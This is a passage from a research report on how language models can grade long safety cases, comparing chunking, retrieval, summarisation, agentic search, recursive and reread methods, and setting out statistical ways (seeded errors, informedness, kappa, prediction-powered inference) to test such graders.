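A reviewer who has all the evidence must still judge which doubts matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests a related kind of judgement by asking a model to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers estimate that people would match them 77% of the time.

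With 92 pairs, a score of 60% could be off by about 10 points either way, so the best model may have been barely better than chance. It was probably worse than the experts. In a rerun in November, Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These results show no sign of the steady improvement that newer models show on retrieval. Newer models have not necessarily become worse at this, though, because differences of a few points are within the margin of error.

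Length can't explain these results, because a research proposal is far shorter than a safety case. A grader could therefore recall all 333,000 tokens perfectly and still be unable to tell a fatal defeater from a trivial one.

Choosing between research proposals requires predicting which idea will prove more valuable, whereas someone reviewing a safety case can often check whether evidence supports a claim. Models may well be better at this kind of checking. But a reviewer also has to decide which remaining doubts are acceptable, and that is more like choosing between proposals.

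### No full-length test found

We found no study that gave a language model a full-length safety case with known flaws, although one may exist. The closest studies of safety cases each lack something important.

| Study | What the model received | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | whole cases of 24 to 76 elements | a few errors of form that the cases happened to contain |
| Gohar and Lutz | one claim at a time | 123 defeaters written by experts |
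| Viger | parts of two larger cases | none, because reviewers rated the output instead |

The two cases that Viger's group used have 317 and 506 elements in full, so researchers have access to larger cases. At 20 words an element, though, even the larger one is only about 13,500 tokens, roughly 4% of the 500-page case. The catch rate and false alarm rate of any current model on a real 500-page safety case remain unknown.

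## Grading a long document in pieces

Software can cut a 333,000-token safety case into short pieces, let the grader search it, or have the grader read it more than once, so the grader doesn't have to process it all in one call. Short inputs avoid much of the accuracy loss that comes with length, but using them often separates passages that matter only in combination.

| Method | What the model reads | What it passes on | What is easily lost |
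|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts | one piece per call | a verdict with reasons | links between pieces |
| Retrieval | passages that match a question | an answer to the question | anything nobody asked about |
| Summaries of summaries | one piece, then groups of summaries | a shorter text | details and limits on claims |
| Search with notes | search results and its own notes | updated notes | pages it never opened, notes it dropped |
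| Recursive language model | the text's length and opening, then the results of its own code | values stored by a program | anything the code didn't ask for |
| Reading twice | the whole text plus earlier reasoning | a new verdict | little text, but early mistakes can persist |

### Separate verdicts on each piece

The simplest method cuts the text into equal pieces. Each model call contains the criteria and one piece, and a program or a final model call combines the verdicts. A 333,000-token document makes 42 pieces of about 8,000 tokens each. Apart from the repeated criteria, the grader reads about as many tokens as it would if it read the whole document in one call.

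Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, divide the possible losses into three factors:

share of the ideal score kept = T × C × M

T is the share of the ideal score that a perfect combining step could reach with perfect notes on every piece. C is the share of T that the actual combining step keeps, and M is the share that remains when real notes replace the perfect ones. If T is 0.6 and C and M are both 0.9, the method keeps about 49% of the ideal score (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9). A better model can raise C and M but not T, which depends on what the notes leave out.

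Xu and colleagues tested splitting on inputs of 128K tokens, using 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Splitting made little difference when the task was to look up a value, but it helped with summarizing, answering questions about a text, and tasks like finding the second-smallest number in a long list. It did worse than a single reading at identifying a character from a long dialogue, where the clues were spread over many pieces.

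The number task also shows why the instructions for each piece matter. If every call returns only the second-smallest number in its piece, the combined answer may be wrong, so each call has to return the two smallest. Similarly, a grader that only checks whether each piece contradicts itself will miss a conflict between a two-minute warning in chapter 2 and a 90-second warning in chapter 9. If each call instead lists every warning time with its page number, the combining step can reveal the conflict.

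A cut can also fall in the middle of an argument. For long legal documents, *LLMs for LLMs* (2025) covers each cut with an extra piece made from the end of one piece and the start of the next. The safety case would then have 83 pieces instead of 42. Xu and colleagues found that an overlap of 1,000 tokens had mixed and mostly marginal benefits. This kind of overlap also can't join passages hundreds of pages apart.

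In the same experiments, the best piece size ranged from 4K to 32K tokens, depending on the model and the task, but trying each size on five sample documents was usually enough to find one close to the best.

### How errors add up

Suppose the grader wrongly faults 2% of sound pieces, independently of each other, and rejects the document if it faults any piece. It would then wrongly reject a sound document of 42 pieces 57% of the time (1 − 0.98^42), or 81% of the time with the extra overlapping pieces. For 95% of sound 42-piece documents to pass, the grader could wrongly fault only about 0.12% of sound pieces.

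A stricter rule for rejection reduces false alarms but misses more flaws. The next table assumes that a flawed document has one bad piece, which the grader faults 80% of the time. The last row assumes that a second call reviews each reported fault and dismisses half of the false ones and a quarter of the real ones. Those rates are roughly what a second call achieved when reviewing the plot holes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported.

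| The document fails if | Sound documents rejected | Flawed documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| the grader faults at least one piece | 57% | 91% |
| the grader faults at least two pieces | 21% | 49% |
| a second call upholds at least one fault | 34% | 74% |

The 91% overstates how well the grader performs, because it finds the real flaw only 80% of the time. In the remaining cases it rejects the document for a false reason. Requiring two faults works badly here because the second is always a false alarm.

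None of these rules detects a contradiction between two pieces. To look for contradictions directly, the grader would have to read every pair of pieces, which takes 42 × 41 ÷ 2 = 861 calls. At 16,000 tokens a call, that is about 13.8 million tokens, or $110 at Claude Fable 5.2's input price. The cost is bearable, but if the grader wrongly faulted 2% of pairs, it would raise about 17 false alarms in a sound document. For 95% of sound documents to pass, it could wrongly fault only about one pair in 17,000.

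In practice, a grader's errors on different pieces of a document are unlikely to be independent. If an odd phrase that recurs in every chapter confuses the grader, the false alarms will cluster in a few documents. The average number of false alarms per document stays the same, but more sound documents have none.

Averaging is another way to combine verdicts, but it can hide a serious flaw. If nine parts of a document score 5 out of 5 and one scores 1, the average is 4.6. Averaging may be acceptable for an essay, but a safety case can fail because of one unsupported claim.

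A system for reviewing grant applications uses a weighted average of this kind. In *SAGE*, Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026) broke a foundation's criteria into 228 small checks, such as whether the budget fits the planned activities. The software uses a fixed map to select which parts of the application to give the model for each group of checks. If a part is missing, the software flags this to the model, which makes some omissions easy to find. Reviewing 35 applications took 2,974 calls, or about 85 each.

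The system's overall scores agreed only modestly with those of the original reviewers, who had never seen its output. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.29, and the system's scores were on average 0.57 points too generous on a five-point scale. When reviewers later reassessed the applications after seeing the system's drafts, kappa for the individual criteria was 0.58, against 0.33 for a simpler system that used one call per criterion. But the reviewers had seen only the first system's drafts, which may have brought their scores closer to its own, so the 0.29 is a better guide to how the system would do alone.

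### Retrieving passages for each question

Retrieval starts from a question instead of a piece of text. A search tool ranks passages by how well their words or meaning match the question, and the grader reads only the best matches. For the question "what evidence supports the two-minute warning?", the grader would probably get the claim and parts of the test report, but probably not the description of the airspace with the helicopter base, because that passage doesn't mention warnings.

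Scattered evidence is also harder for graders to use. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) had models mark the relevant parts of documents, and the models did worse when those parts were in several separate places.

Finding a statement also doesn't show whether it is still true. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, examined 306 questions about long chat histories where the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had received all the evidence it needed. It failed 36 of them, and in 16 of those failures it used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts, a mistake that better retrieval couldn't have prevented.

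The problem is worse when the search tool ignores the order of events. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, studied logs in which a service repeatedly gains and loses permission to write to a database. They compared histories that differ only in the order of the last two events, so that the right answer flips. If a log has m events about one permission and the tool keeps b lines without regard to order, the error rate is at least

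1/2 − b/(m − 1)

With 41 events and room for 10 lines, the answer is wrong at least 25% of the time, however good the model is. A safety case will rarely revise one value 41 times, so this limit should seldom apply. In practice, a grading system should retrieve every revision of a value with its date, instead of only the passages that match best.

### Summaries of summaries

In hierarchical summarising, a model summarises each piece, then summarises groups of those summaries, and repeats this until one summary is left. If each summary of the safety case is 1,000 tokens long and each merging call takes up to eight of them, the 42 summaries become six and then one. This takes only 49 calls, but the grader bases its verdict on a summary 0.3% as long as the original.

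A model can lose a detail at each stage. If it keeps the date of the recordings 70% of the time at each of the three stages, the date reaches the final summary 34% of the time. Details that limit a claim are especially at risk. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Even when told to be accurate, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B stated the findings too broadly in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of an overly broad statement were nearly five times as high in model summaries as in human ones. In a safety case, a summary could remove the defeater by changing "the software warned in time in tests with airliners" to "the software warns in time".

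Merging can also add errors, because a later summary may repeat or build on an invented detail in an earlier one. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, reduced this problem by including passages from the source when merging summaries. They used Llama 3.1 models on court documents averaging 156,000 tokens and novels averaging 133,000, split into 8K-token pieces. The version that most often performed best gave each merging call both the summaries and important sentences copied from the original. Its summaries scored higher on automatic measures of faithfulness than those from ordinary merging, but nobody used the summaries to grade the documents.

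Using summaries to find relevant passages is safer than grading from them. The summaries can show which chapters discuss radar failure, for example, and the grader can then read those chapters in full.

### Agents that search and keep notes

An agent is a model that can use tools over many steps, so it can choose each search after seeing the results of the last one. In November 2026, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia published *You don't need long context*, the broadest comparison of searching this way with reading the whole text. They stored each document as a file and gave the agent the question and simple search commands. The agent searches for a keyword, reads up to 8,000 characters around a match, and tries related words if necessary.

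When the agent's context reaches a set length, such as 12,000 tokens, it writes a short recap of its best answer so far, the evidence with exact values and locations, its failed attempts, and the remaining plan. The software then starts a new conversation with only the task and the recap. The researchers found that good recaps include what the agent needs next, while ordinary summaries overemphasize whatever came up often.

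The table compares the scores for the whole text with those of an agent whose context never exceeded 16K tokens.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.5, whole text | Claude Opus 4.5, agent | GPT-5.6 Sol, whole text | GPT-5.6 Sol, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (sets of real documents) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| LOONG (financial reports, legal cases, papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| Counting-Stars (recovering scattered numbers) | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
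| BABILong (facts hidden in books) | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| RULER, 256K and 500K | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |

The largest gains probably exaggerate the benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 accepts only 200,000 tokens, so the RULER inputs didn't fit. GPT-5.6 Sol accepts more than a million, yet it found only 80% of single needles when given the whole text. The same model had near-perfect recall at 512K tokens in the tests by Yen and colleagues, so something in the Nvidia set-up, such as cut or rejected inputs, may have lowered its score. AA-LCR is a fairer test because its inputs of about 100,000 tokens fit both models. The agent helped the older Opus 4.5 a lot on that test but made no real difference to GPT-5.6 Sol.

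LongBench v2 also appears to show little difference, with changes of −0.4 points for Opus 4.5 and +1.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol's "whole text" version probably searched the documents too, because it used only about 18,000 new input tokens per question, which seems far too few for documents of 8,000 to 2 million words.

The clearest loss was on FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each require facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. Accuracy was lower with recaps in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.7 points for Opus 4.5 and 1.5 to 3.3 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both versions of the agent searched for articles, but only one used recaps, so the recaps probably caused the drop. A grader that has to combine evidence from many documents has a similar task.

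On tests of programming and tool use, the two models lost at most 2.2 points and sometimes gained. Some open models did much worse with short contexts. On the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3 Coder Next's score fell from 53.0% to 3.6% with a 16K context limit, mostly because its long outputs left too little room for progress between recaps. Gemma 4 31B's score held steady at 32K but fell from 65.2% to 58.0% at 16K.

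At list prices, the agent cut the cost of running AA-LCR and LOONG by about half to two thirds. Belcak and colleagues estimate savings of up to 233 times, but they assume that providers would charge less per token for short contexts. On FRAMES, the recaps raised GPT-5.6 Sol's cost at list prices from $207 to as much as $272.

None of these tests involved grading. The instructions tell the agent to "read only what you need", which suits answering a question but not reviewing a document. An agent checking the two-minute claim might open the test report and note the date of the recordings, but it has no reason to look for a helicopter base. A checklist item could prompt it to check whether anything at the site has changed since the developer collected the test data. Software could also record which pages the agent never opened, so a reviewer knows what the verdict doesn't cover.

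The agent's notes are another weak point. Guo and Guo asked Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, to keep a record of current permissions and rewrite it after every 16 log entries. After 256 entries, its answers were no better than chance. The record had space left, but the model had dropped permissions it treated as inactive. The record mentioned the permission in question in only 8 of 80 cases.

Yet the same model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 log entries correctly when it read them one at a time. When the model interpreted each entry and ordinary code updated the record, accuracy after 256 entries was 80%, compared with 48% when the model read the whole log. The advantage is smaller for stronger models. At 256 entries, gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, scored 95% when it read the whole log, about 4 points lower than when code updated the record. At 1,024 entries, it scored 87% when it read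 the whole log and 99% when code updated the record.

Fan and colleagues also record which facts depend on which others. When a fact changes, code flags everything that relied on it. In their tests on conversations, 36% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers reflected the current facts with this method, compared with 15% when the model was given the full history. That is still low, even though the conversations were at most about 15,000 tokens long. If a change note withdraws a test from a safety case, the same design could flag every claim that relies on that test.

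### Recursive language models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave the text outside the main model's context altogether. A program holds it as a variable, and the main model sees only its length, a short opening passage and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then works in a loop:

1. It writes code to inspect or divide the text.
2. The code can call a language model on any number of pieces and store the answers.
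3. The main model sees a shortened version of what the code printed and writes more code.
4. The loop ends when the code stores a final answer.

For the safety case, the code could call a smaller model on each chapter to list every statement about warning times, with page numbers. The code could then sort the statements and compare the numbers itself, so it would need about one call per chapter instead of 861 calls for all the pairs. A contradiction will still be missed if the model leaves out a statement or files it under a different subject.

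The method did especially well at this kind of comparison on Oolong-Pairs, a version of the Oolong counting test that asks which pairs of entries meet a condition. The scores below are for GPT-5, which used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on individual pieces.

| Test | Input length | Whole text | Periodic summaries | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oolong | 131K | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
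| Oolong-Pairs | 32K | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |
| Questions about code | 23K to 4.2M | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (1,000 documents) | 6M to 11M | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 |

GPT-5 accepts 272,000 tokens, so it scored 0.0 on BrowseComp-Plus only because the documents didn't fit. Some of the code questions didn't fit either. The Oolong inputs did, but a 12-point gain on 50 questions could be chance. The gain on Oolong-Pairs is far too large to be chance. GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, wrote the summaries, which may have lowered that method's scores. Newer models may also do much better with the whole text.

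A recursive model's final score depends heavily on its first plan for dividing the task, even though the model often recovers from a bad plan. When the calls that handled the pieces could write code and make further calls, GPT-5's score on Oolong-Pairs rose to 76.0. But adding one more level of calls lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on Oolong from 48.0 to 26.0, because the model made more programming errors and they spread to the lower levels.

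Costs also varied widely. On Oolong, runs cost an average of $0.43, with a standard deviation of $0.85, compared with $0.14 for a single reading. A few runs in which an answer was hard to find were very expensive, so a regulator would need a spending limit and a rule for runs that reach it.

### Reading twice

A reviewer often knows what to look for only after finishing a document. A language model has a particular reason to reread, because it processes each token using only earlier ones, so what it finds on page 400 can't change how it processed page 20.

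Zou and Tang (2026), in *Trace as State*, use a simple memory argument to illustrate why it helps to have relevant information before reading. Suppose a text describes a series of changes to a system with four possible states. A reader who knows the starting state only has to remember the current one, which takes 2 bits, while one who learns it at the end may have to remember where each of the four would have led, which takes up to 8 bits. For s states, the figures are log₂ s and up to s × log₂ s bits. Real models also keep information about every earlier token, so the argument gives a reason to try their method but doesn't prove that it works.

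In the method, a model first reads the text and reasons about the question five times. The software then puts all five reasoning traces in front of the text, and the model reads everything again. As a control, the researchers put the same traces after the text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The GraphWalks scores are for questions about a point's parents.

| Model | Test | One reading | Traces after the text | Traces before the text |
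|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | GraphWalks, 256K | 29.2 | 43.0 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | MRCR, 512K | 45.4 | 49.4 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | a new novel | 60.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | GraphWalks, 256K | 60.8 | 71.0 | 96.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | MRCR, 512K | 36.2 | 40.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | a new novel | 37.0 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | GraphWalks, 256K | 66.4 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
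| GLM-5.2 | MRCR, 512K | 42.6 | 44.6 | 55.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | a new novel | 43.0 | 65.0 | 66.0 |

The novel, at 400,000 to 700,000 tokens, is the closest of these to a safety case. The full method raised scores on it by 13 to 23 points, but the position of the traces accounted for only 1 or 2 points. With 20 questions, such a small difference could easily be chance. So reusing earlier reasoning traces seems to help with a long natural text, but there is little evidence that the traces have to come first.

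In further tests with DeepSeek on GraphWalks, repeating the text and the question raised the score from 29.2 to 50.0, even without any traces. Repeating only the question, once before the text and once after, raised the score to 53.0 with almost no extra computation. On GraphWalks' harder breadth-first questions, repeating only the question added just 1.8 points. A grader could still try stating its criteria both before and after the document.

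Traces from unrelated problems lowered the score to 14.2, so misleading notes can make results noticeably worse. If the first reading produces the mistaken conclusion that the test report covers helicopters, the second reading may start from it.

Six readings of the safety case would use about 2 million input tokens plus the traces and cost about $16 at Claude Fable 5.2's price, before any discount for reused text. The method also needs access to the model's raw reasoning, which some providers don't offer. When Zou and Tang reused only the final answers, DeepSeek scored 45.4 instead of 81.8.

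### Splitting along the claims of a safety case

A safety case's tree of claims is a better guide to splitting it than page numbers are. At the bottom of the tree, the model is given one claim in each call, along with the evidence cited for it, and judges whether the evidence is good enough. Higher up, it is given one claim and the sub-claims directly below it, and judges whether the sub-claims would be enough to support the claim if they were all true. A program then carries failures upwards, so the top claim loses its support if a sub-claim it depends on fails.

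This keeps a claim together with its evidence, even if they are hundreds of pages apart. It also makes the supporting documents manageable, because the grader can read each one in a separate call.

The weakness is that in each call the model assumes the other branches are sound and use words in the same way. Suppose in the software tests "dangerous approach" means passing within three miles, but in the simulator trial with controllers it means passing within five. Each branch is sound by its own definition. When the model judges the top claim, it sees the same phrase in both sub-claims and has no reason to object, yet nothing shows that the software warns of approaches between three and five miles.

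Other shared flaws can go undetected in the same way. Both branches might rely on the assumption that radar data arrive without delay, and each call might rate it as minor because neither call includes everything that depends on it. The tree also reflects the developer's view of what is relevant, so if the developer never connected the airspace description to the test report, a split along the tree won't connect them either.

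Looking for some of these flaws takes fairly little compute. Every call could include the case's list of definitions and assumptions, and each extra call could check one term or assumption across every passage that uses it. With 60 terms and 5,000 tokens of passages for each, the extra calls would add 300,000 tokens, which is less than one more reading of the case. Nobody appears to have tested this method on a real safety case. It would probably catch the two meanings of "dangerous approach", but not an assumption that the developer never wrote down, such as that today's traffic resembles the traffic in the recordings.

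## How to test a grader at the length it will be used

A regulator or laboratory could measure the catch rate of any of these methods on a full-length safety case. The testers would need a real case of the right length, engineers who can insert known flaws into copies of it, and a plan for separating the effect of length from other reasons a grader might fail.

### Seeded errors and harmless edits

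The testers start with a safety case that a regulator has already accepted, and change one section in each copy. A seeded copy contains one error, such as a test report on 1,000 encounters where the argument gives the number as 10,000. A matched clean copy contains an edit of about the same size in the same place that leaves the section sound, such as replacing "two minutes" with "120 seconds". The grader judges each copy in a separate call, and its instructions don't indicate which kind it has.

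The clean copies expose graders that score well without finding errors. A grader that always faults the section will also fault the clean copy, and so will a grader that reacts to signs of editing, such as a change of style.

Each copy should contain only one seeded error, because a grader that stops listing errors early would miss some regardless of how hard they are to find. The grader should get credit for finding the error only if it points to the right passages and gives the right reason. An engineer should check every apparent false alarm, because the accepted case may contain real flaws that nobody noticed.

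A hundred readings of a 333,000-token case would cost about $270 at Claude Fable 5.2's input price. The engineers' time would cost far more.

### Changing length, position and distance separately

If the testers change several things at once, they can't tell which one caused a drop in the score. Each comparison below changes one thing and rules out one explanation.

| What changes | What stays the same | Explanation it can rule out |
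|---|---|---|
| Length of the input | the errors, and where they sit relative to the whole | the errors are too hard at any length |
| Position of the error | the errors and the length | the errors happened to sit in a bad place |
| Distance between two conflicting statements | the statements and the length | length alone makes the grader miss contradictions |

For the length comparison, the shortest input contains only the passages needed to recognise the error. If the grader misses the error there, it lacks judgement or knowledge, and splitting the document better won't help. The testers then add chapters from the same case until the input reaches the full 333,000 tokens. These chapters are better padding than unrelated essays, which a model can ignore more easily, but the testers must check that none of them resolves the error. The clean copies need the same padding, because false alarms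 can also rise with length.

The effect of distance between two statements is harder to isolate, because moving one of them also changes its position in the document. A tester can keep one statement on page 250 and put the other on page 251, 350 or 450, then repeat the test with pages 249, 150 and 50. Testing the grader on errors that can be found from a single passage, placed on the same pages, shows how much of any drop in accuracy comes from position.

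Using the same errors at every length makes the comparison more sensitive, but 60 errors may still be too few. Suppose the grader catches 51 of them in a short input and 45 at full length, missing eight it had caught and catching two it had missed. If length made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still happen about 11% of the time. With 120 errors and the same proportions, the chance would be about 1%.

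### Informedness

A single number for comparing graders has to reward catches and penalise false alarms. The simplest is informedness, which W. J. Youden proposed for diagnostic tests in 1950:

informedness = catch rate − false alarm rate

Informedness is the share of seeded errors a grader catches minus the share of clean sections it faults, and it runs from −1 to 1. A grader that rejects everything gets 1 − 1 = 0, one that accepts everything gets 0 − 0 = 0, and random guessing also averages 0. If a grader catches 45 of 60 seeded errors and faults 6 of 40 clean sections, its informedness is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60.

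*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing language model judges by their balanced accuracy, and shows how other measures can lead to a different choice. In one example, two judges look for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one.

| Judge | Violations caught | Sound responses faulted | Accuracy | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 of 83 | 133 of 917 | 85% | 0.61 |
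| B | 47 of 83 | 69 of 917 | 90% | 0.49 |

B scores higher on accuracy because most of the responses are sound. Collot and colleagues prefer A, which catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra catch. Informedness weights one catch in this set the same as about 11 false alarms (917 ÷ 83), so A scores much higher on that measure. Someone who thinks a catch is worth only three false alarms should choose B. A regulator should therefore set its own limits on both rates, then use informedness to compare the graders that meet them.

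Informedness doesn't depend on how common errors are, which is useful because a seeded test has far more errors than a real safety case. In the 60-error example, 45 of the grader's 51 reports are right, or 88%. That share would fall to about 21% if only 5% of the sections in a real case were flawed and the grader's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

### What 60 errors can establish

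With 60 seeded errors, a measured catch rate of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. The false alarm rate comes from only 40 clean sections, and its interval of about 7% to 29% is wider relative to the rate itself. Informedness could be anywhere from about 0.41 to 0.72. Two graders that score 0.60 and 0.50 on a test this small may be equally good.

A grader that catches 60 out of 60 errors may still have a miss rate of up to about 5%. At that rate, the chance of catching 60 in a row is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. To bring the limit down to 1%, the grader would have to catch 299 errors without a miss.

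These calculations assume that the results are independent. A grader may do well with the layout and vocabulary of one air traffic case and badly with those of a reactor case, so 60 errors in copies of the air traffic case are not a random sample of errors in safety cases. Ten errors in each of six cases would be better evidence than 60 in one.

### Why seeded errors may be easier to find

A test with seeded errors can overstate how well a grader catches real ones, because the developer's own review has already removed most of the obvious real errors. Suppose half of the errors in a draft are easy to catch and half are hard, and the developer removes 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Only one in eight of the remaining errors is easy. A grader that catches 90% of easy errors and 40% of hard ones would catch 65% of the errors in a seeded test with equal numbers of each, but about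 46% of those left in the draft.

Seeded errors also differ in kind from real ones. When an engineer seeds an error by changing a number in one place, the rest of the document contradicts it, but a developer with a mistaken belief will repeat it in every chapter. Testers can also seed only the errors they think of, so they would miss a flaw like the recordings without helicopters, which arose because nobody thought of helicopters.

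Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also note, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, that labelled sets can differ from the texts a judge grades in use, because people often build these sets to study the judge's mistakes. None of this research measures how much easier seeded errors are to catch than real ones, but a regulator could find out from its own archive. Old drafts contain flaws that reviewers found and developers then fixed, and testers could put those flaws back. The test would still leave out flaws that nobody found, but its errors would be more like those the grader meets in use.

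Authors may also learn to write in ways that raise their grades, so the test should include documents written by people who want them accepted.

### Checks that need no known errors

Some checks need only the document. Testers change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, or grade the document in a different way, and see whether the verdict changes.

| Check | What a changed verdict suggests | What an unchanged verdict can't show |
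|---|---|---|
| Shuffle independent sections | the verdict depends on position | that the grader compared the sections with each other |
| Add irrelevant text | length or distraction affects the verdict | that the verdict was right without the extra text |
| Repeat the grading | chance affects the verdict | that the grader isn't making the same mistake every time |
| Grade the whole, then the pieces | one method loses something the other keeps | that both methods haven't missed the same flaw |

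Shuffling works only if the sections are independent. If a change note withdraws an earlier test, moving the note may change what the document means, and the grader would be right to change its verdict. Testers also have to correct page numbers and cross-references, or the shuffling will introduce errors.

Grading a document several times can catch errors that the grader misses at random, but not errors it misses every time. Suppose a grader misses a quarter of all errors in each reading. If the misses are random, the chance of missing a given error in all three of three readings is 0.25³, or under 2%. If it always misses the same quarter, three readings find no more errors than one. Repeated grading also produces more false alarms. If these are random, a grader that faults 15% of clean sections in one reading would fault 39% of them at least once in three.

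Agreement between different graders has the same limitation. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary clinic in which one AI agent writes an anaesthetist's risk assessment, others write assessments as specialists, and a judge compares them. If the anaesthetist agent misses a critical risk that a specialist agent has found, the judge caps the score and sends the case to a person. But the patient may once have taken bleomycin, a cancer drug that can make high levels of oxygen dangerous years later. If both agents overlook that line in the record, their assessments agree, the score stays high and the judge doesn't send the case to a person.

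### Checking the quotations

A grader should quote the passages behind each verdict, with page numbers. A program can then check that every quotation exists, and a person can judge whether it supports the verdict. The program's check is easy and nearly certain, while the person's judgment takes most of the work.

*LLMs as Assessors* tested models on Wikipedia articles in which people had highlighted every passage relevant to a query. The models had to decide whether an article was relevant and extract the relevant passages. They rarely invented text. In 89% of GPT-4.1 mini's extracts from one collection, fewer than 100 characters had no match in the article.

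Choosing the right text was harder. In GPT-4.1 mini's most precise run on that collection, about 62% of the text it extracted was text that people had highlighted, and it found about 72% of the highlighted text. With one set of examples, Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, extracted more than half of the article in 81% of cases. Extracting that much raises the share of relevant passages the model finds, but a reviewer would learn little from the extract. Precision also tended to be lower when only a small part of a long article was relevant, as is usual in a safety case.

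The next table shows the models' verdicts on whole articles. The irrelevant articles ranked high in search results, so they resembled relevant ones.

| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% | 70.0% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.0% | 22.5% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.8% | 19.4% | 0.37 |

The study used small models, well behind current ones. It also collected verdicts and extracts with separate prompts, so it doesn't show whether a model relied on the passages it extracted. Clegg and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons may come after the fact and can't be trusted to explain what caused the verdict. They also found it hard to match their agents' quotations to the claims they were meant to support, because the text of patient records can be complicated.

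When testers seed an error, they can check the grader's quotation against the passage they changed. An omission leaves nothing to quote, so the grader can only list the pages it searched. A program can check that those pages were in its input.

### Agreement with experts

Seeded tests show whether a grader finds errors that the testers know about. To find out whether its verdicts on ordinary documents are any good, the testers have to compare them with expert verdicts. Suppose an expert and a grader both judge 100 sections:

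| | Expert: flawed | Expert: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: flawed | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Grader: sound | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 87 sections, but they would agree on about 66 by chance (0.23 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.80 = 0.662). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.87 − 0.662) ÷ (1 − 0.662) = 0.62.

Kappa depends on how common flaws are. The grader in the table has a catch rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If it kept those rates in a set where only 4% of sections were flawed, its kappa would fall to 0.32, although the grader would be no worse and its informedness would stay at 0.65. Testers can therefore safely compare kappas only between graders that judged the same set of documents.

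Correlation with expert scores is a poor substitute for agreement, because a grader that always gives one point less than the experts correlates with them perfectly. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with three experts who each scored 1,994 short answers against a reference answer. Only 27 of the 36 models that correlated strongly with the experts also reached the required level of agreement.

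The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.80. Four models had higher average agreement with the experts, with kappas between 0.80 and 0.81. Han and colleagues suggest that such a model may be especially reliable or may be oversimplifying difficult cases. The margin is tiny, and the task is much simpler than reviewing a safety case.

Experts who review safety arguments can agree far less than that. The two reviewers who rated why each cruise control defeater mattered had a kappa of about zero, meaning they agreed about as often as chance would predict, so verdicts like theirs can't show whether a grader is accurate. Testers should have at least two experts judge each item separately and report their kappa before the experts discuss the items. If it is low, the question is probably too vague. "Do the test recordings include helicopters?" is a better question than "Is this doubt serious?"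 because both experts can look up the answer.

Some disagreements will remain after discussion. The testers should keep those items and report them separately, because dropping them would make the test set easier and make the grader look better. Forcing a majority verdict would hide that a competent person could reject the document.

### Correcting an average

Experts can't read everything, but a small sample of their verdicts can correct a grader's average. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for machine-learning predictions in general, adds up two averages:

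corrected average = grader's average over everything + average of (expert − grader) over the sample

Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of 1,000 sections, drawn from many safety cases, is flawed. Experts judge a random sample of 100 and find 20 flawed. From their verdicts alone, the estimated share is 20%, give or take 8 points. The table shows what two graders would add to that estimate.

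| | More accurate grader | Less accurate grader |
|---|---|---|
| Faulted, of all 1,000 sections | 25% | 30% |
| Faulted, of the 100 in the sample | 26% | 30% |
| Flawed sections missed in the sample | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Sound sections faulted in the sample | 7 of 80 | 14 of 80 |
| Corrected estimate | 19% ± 6 | 20% ± 9 |

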